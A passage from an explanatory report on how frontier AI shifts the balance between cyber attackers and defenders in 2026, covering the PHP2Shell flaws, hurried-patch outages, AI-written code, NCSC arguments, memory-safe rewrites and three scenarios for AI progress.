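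An attacker may have known about the flaws even earlier. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, three days before the leaks that Pearlman describes, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Someone in the group may have told an outsider, or someone else may have found the flaws independently.

Some of PHP's maintainers had known about one of the bugs for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). Pearlman thinks AI turned a flaw that had seemed too hard to exploit into a working attack. Software makers keep lists of known bugs they have judged harmless, and better models can make those judgments wrong, a danger the invented example leaves out.

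Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that widespread attacker activity began shortly after the release, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. InfoQ reports that website operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked. A model that found flaws faster wouldn't have saved them much of that time.

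The catastrophe that many people feared didn't follow. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass exploitation. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the lack of mass attacks, because the rush to patch may have prevented them.

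### Outages from hurried defense

Rushing to defend software can also disrupt services. During the PHP emergency, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. In November, a researcher published more than 30 serious flaws in N-central, a tool that IT teams use to manage networks remotely. Its maker, N-able, took the hosted version offline and told other customers to turn off their servers, according to *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026). N-able had seen people scanning for vulnerable systems but had no evidence of a successful attack, so its own precautions caused the interruption.

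The Associated Press reported a string of technology outages that month. The US director of national intelligence attributed one of them, at the National Security Agency, to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies involved said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

### Flaws in AI-written code

AI also affects how many flaws programmers add. Research reviewed by Bengio and colleagues in October 2025 estimated that AI wrote 30% of new Python functions by American open-source contributors in 2024. One study found that AI-written code ran at least three times slower than human-written code, and another found it more complex and harder to maintain. Neither study measured security directly, but reviewers are more likely to miss flaws in complicated code. The models studied were also much less capable than those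 of December 2026.

The balance between attack and defense depends more on flaws added per month than on flaws per line. Anthropic says its engineers produce eight times as much code a day as before. A company with that increase would have to cut flaws per line to an eighth of the earlier rate to keep the monthly total constant. If it cut them only to a quarter, it would still add flaws twice as fast as before. In the invented example, that would eventually double both the hidden flaws and the waiting fixes.

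Agents can also review code before release. If they caught 80% of the flaws, eight times as much code of the same quality would add only 1.6 times as many flaws a month as before.

The surge of fixes mostly reflects better searching of old code, so it can't show which of these is happening. To find out, researchers would have to search equally hard for flaws in similar products, some written with current models and some without, and compare how many serious flaws each team had added per month. They would also have to count flaws introduced by the fixes, since a repair like PHP's adds thousands of lines that can contain new ones.

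### The case that attackers gain

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that attackers can use agents more freely than defenders can. Chismon begins with software security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones.

As Martin summarizes the argument, an attacker gets a clear signal when an exploit works, which suits an automated agent, while a defender often can't tell whether an action worked. A failed attack may have no consequences for the attacker, but a bad patch can disconnect every employee who works from home. Because mistakes can do so much damage and success is so hard to measure, Chismon thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

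The argument that defenders lack clear signals of success applies better to protecting a live network than to repairing code. A software developer can automatically check whether an exploit still works after a patch and whether the program still passes its tests. Attackers also lack clear signals in long operations.

Human approval can be fast. In CISA's simulated attack on a water utility, the staff isolated computers within 2 to 20 minutes. But people can respond to only a limited number of alerts at that speed, and attackers can add agents far more easily than a utility can hire staff.

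Defenders can also let agents take some actions alone. The NCSC suggests judging each action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. If an undetected intruder would cost a company $1 million and wrongly isolating one laptop would cost $200, isolating it is worthwhile when the chance of an intrusion is above 0.02%. If a mistaken change to the company's firewall would cost $500,000, the chance has to be above 33%. An agent could therefore safely isolate laptops by itself long before anyone would trust it to change the firewall.

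Old systems are a harder problem. In the speech Martin describes, Horne said organizations had "collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap" by running products their makers no longer support and delaying upgrades. Even attackers linked to governments often got in through flaws that already had patches. A hospital whose equipment can no longer receive fixes gains nothing from an agent that finds new flaws, but an agent that exploits old ones makes the hospital easier to attack. The attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn of 2026 used only familiar weaknesses, which supports this argument.

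### The case that defenders gain

The NCSC's annual review concludes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own or run the systems, so they can monitor and change them and decide what counts as acceptable behavior. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, proposes using AI to strengthen systems in advance and improve detection and response.

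Defenders don't always know what is happening on their own networks. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bulgarian government said it had cut off attackers who had been inside its administration's networks for five years. The NCSC says the defenders' advantage "is not a given" and requires investment.

Makers of closed-source software have another advantage, because they can search code that attackers can't see. Childs's comment that AI is still weaker at attacking closed-source software supports this, but makers lose part of that advantage when they publish a patch. Open-source code is visible to everyone. In May 2026 NHS England, which runs much of England's health service, ordered staff to make nearly all its public code private because AI is good at finding flaws, according to Steelwise's *The NCSC says brace for a patch wave*. Hiding code may slow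 attackers, but it doesn't remove any flaws, and anyone who already has a copy can keep searching it. Hiding code also stops friendly outsiders from finding and reporting problems.

Defenders can test software before releasing it, before attackers have a chance to exploit it. This helps new products most. Testing before release can reduce the flaws that programmers add to an old product, but it does nothing about flaws in the versions customers already use.

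Some defenders also get the best models first. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI kept Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 from the public while software makers used them to fix their products. Open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones by four to seven months, which would give these defenders a head start of about that length. The PHP fix took about ten weeks to prepare. If customers needed another two months to install it, the whole process would take a little over four months, or all of the shortest head start and more than half of the longest.

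Finding flaws before attackers do helps only organizations that can deal with the results. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* lists what the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks these organizations need, including ways to discard false alarms, decide which flaws matter most and fix the underlying causes. Large software companies have teams for this, but a volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings may receive more reports than they can handle.

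### Rewriting and verifying software

AI could give defenders a more lasting advantage by making vulnerable code easier to replace. CyberMaterial summarizes NCSC advice that software makers adopt memory-safe languages and technologies that limit the damage from a break-in. A memory-safe language stops a program from reading or overwriting memory it shouldn't access. In older languages such as C, a small mistake can allow this and let an attacker take control. Switching to a memory-safe language removes most such flaws, including ones nobody has found.

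Rewriting a large program still takes a lot of checking. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines. If agents rewrote all of it and each human reviewer checked 1,000 lines a day, the review would take one person 160 years, or a team of 100 about 19 months. Rewriting only the parts that handle data from untrusted sources would be far quicker and would probably remove much of the risk.

Formal verification can give a stronger guarantee. A programmer states exactly what the software must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code does it. Bengio and colleagues note that better mathematical reasoning in AI models also helps verify safety-critical software. They describe systems that pair a language model with a program that checks each step of a proof. Nobody has to trust the model, because the checker rejects any proof with a mistake.

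A memory-safe language would not have prevented the missing permission check in the hospital archive described earlier. A proof covers only what the programmer thought to state, so it would have caught the missing check only if someone had stated which users may see which documents.

### Three paths through the decade

Whether attackers or defenders gain depends partly on how fast AI improves. The table uses three doubling times for the length of security tasks that models can complete. The middle one is AISI's estimate, and the others are illustrative.

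| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in attackers' abilities while a fix waits two months | Gap created by a six-month head start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slowing | 12 months | 1.1-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Steady | 4.7 months | 1.3-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Accelerating | 2 months | 2-fold | 8-fold |

If progress slows and tools change little from year to year, defenders have time to find and fix old flaws. Attackers eventually get equally good models, but they use them on code that defenders have already searched. The makers of well-maintained products should gain within a few years, while attackers keep their advantage over neglected systems.

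If models improve steadily, each generation finds flaws that the previous one missed. The surge of 2026 would repeat, perhaps several times a year, and each time the falling risk in the invented example would rise again. Products that update themselves could cope. Organizations that install fixes every quarter would always have hundreds waiting to be installed, so attackers would gain against them even as the software improved.

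The transition is most dangerous if progress accelerates. Attackers' abilities could double while a single fix is waiting to be installed, and staff would have little time to approve each response. Defenders would have to let agents act alone, with the risks that Chismon describes, or leave many attacks unanswered. But the same progress could make it cheap to rewrite and verify most of the important software, so defenders might end up with a larger advantage than on the other two paths. The outcome would depend on whether defenders finished that work before attackers exploited the remaining flaws.

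On all three paths, software that its makers support and customers update quickly does better than software nobody maintains. Defenders could therefore gain on average while the worst-protected organizations become much easier to attack.

### Measures that help on every path

An organization can reduce its risk by connecting fewer systems to the internet. If it has 50 exposed systems, and each has an independent 1% chance of a break-in each month, the chance of at least one break-in is 39% a month. With ten systems, it is 10%. Even if better AI doubled the risk for each system, the chance with ten systems would be 18%, less than half the original 39% with 50. The NCSC recommended this measure first in its advice after the Zero Energy test, and KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC also recommended patching within hours.

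Faster patching helps whichever path AI coding ability takes, because it shortens the time in which a published fix helps attackers more than customers. SQ Magazine reports that the NCSC recommends automatic updates, including for computers built into other equipment, and installing updates by default. Koch (2026) suggests in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* that company boards track how long patches take. But automatic updates can spread a faulty patch, or a malicious one like the SolarWinds backdoor, to every customer at once. Updating a few machines first and making patches easy to reverse limit the damage but cause some delay.

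Memory-safe languages help however fast AI coding ability improves, because they remove memory flaws without anyone having to find them. The benefits take years to arrive, so starting early matters most if progress is fast. If progress is slow, agents will help less with the rewriting, and software makers will have to concentrate on the most exposed code.

The value of early access for defenders depends more on the trend. The same six months gives them an eightfold lead in the fastest case and only a 1.4-fold lead in the slowest. Early access is worth having in both cases, especially for makers of widely used software, since one repair protects thousands of organizations. RUSI warns that defenders who need the best commercial tools may come to depend on the companies that provide them. Access can also end suddenly, as it did for Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

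Recovery plans work even against an attack that nobody predicted. Koch cites a European survey of small and medium-sized businesses in which 90% said a cybersecurity problem would seriously affect them within a week, and 57% said it could well put them out of business. A company that can restore its systems in two days is in a much better position, whether a person, an AI agent or a bad patch caused the failure. It has to practice, because an untested backup may not work. Backups do little against spying, though, because they can't undo the theft of data.

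### What governments and companies have committed to

Britain has set aside £70 million for a center that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. It has allocated another £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive agents. The NCSC will provide the platform and information about threats, and companies and open-source developers will build the agents. According to Computer Weekly, the longer-term plan is to pair agents that search for weaknesses with agents that defend against them, possibly without human intervention.

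The first phase will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. Blocking is the kind of action on live systems that Chismon says agents aren't ready to take unsupervised. The NCSC plans a research program on how to make it safe. An earlier government project that only searched for flaws has had more success. Officials planned it as a four-week pilot but extended it to live government systems, where it found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical.

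In the United States, CISA sets patching deadlines for civilian federal agencies. On 10 November it gave them three days to fix two flaws that attackers were exploiting in an email security product, and until the end of the month to fix another in Outlook. These orders cover only a small part of the country's computers, but they put exploited flaws ahead of the thousands that attackers aren't using.

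AI developers have mostly offered early or restricted access to their models, as in Anthropic's initiative to secure critical software. They can change or withdraw these programs when they choose.

None of these commitments requires a software company to pay when an attacker gets in through its insecure product. The British government plans to consult on whether to make such companies liable. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that companies already know how to build secure products but lack the commercial incentives. Better AI lowers the cost of secure software, but customers who can't tell which products are secure still have little reason to pay more for them.
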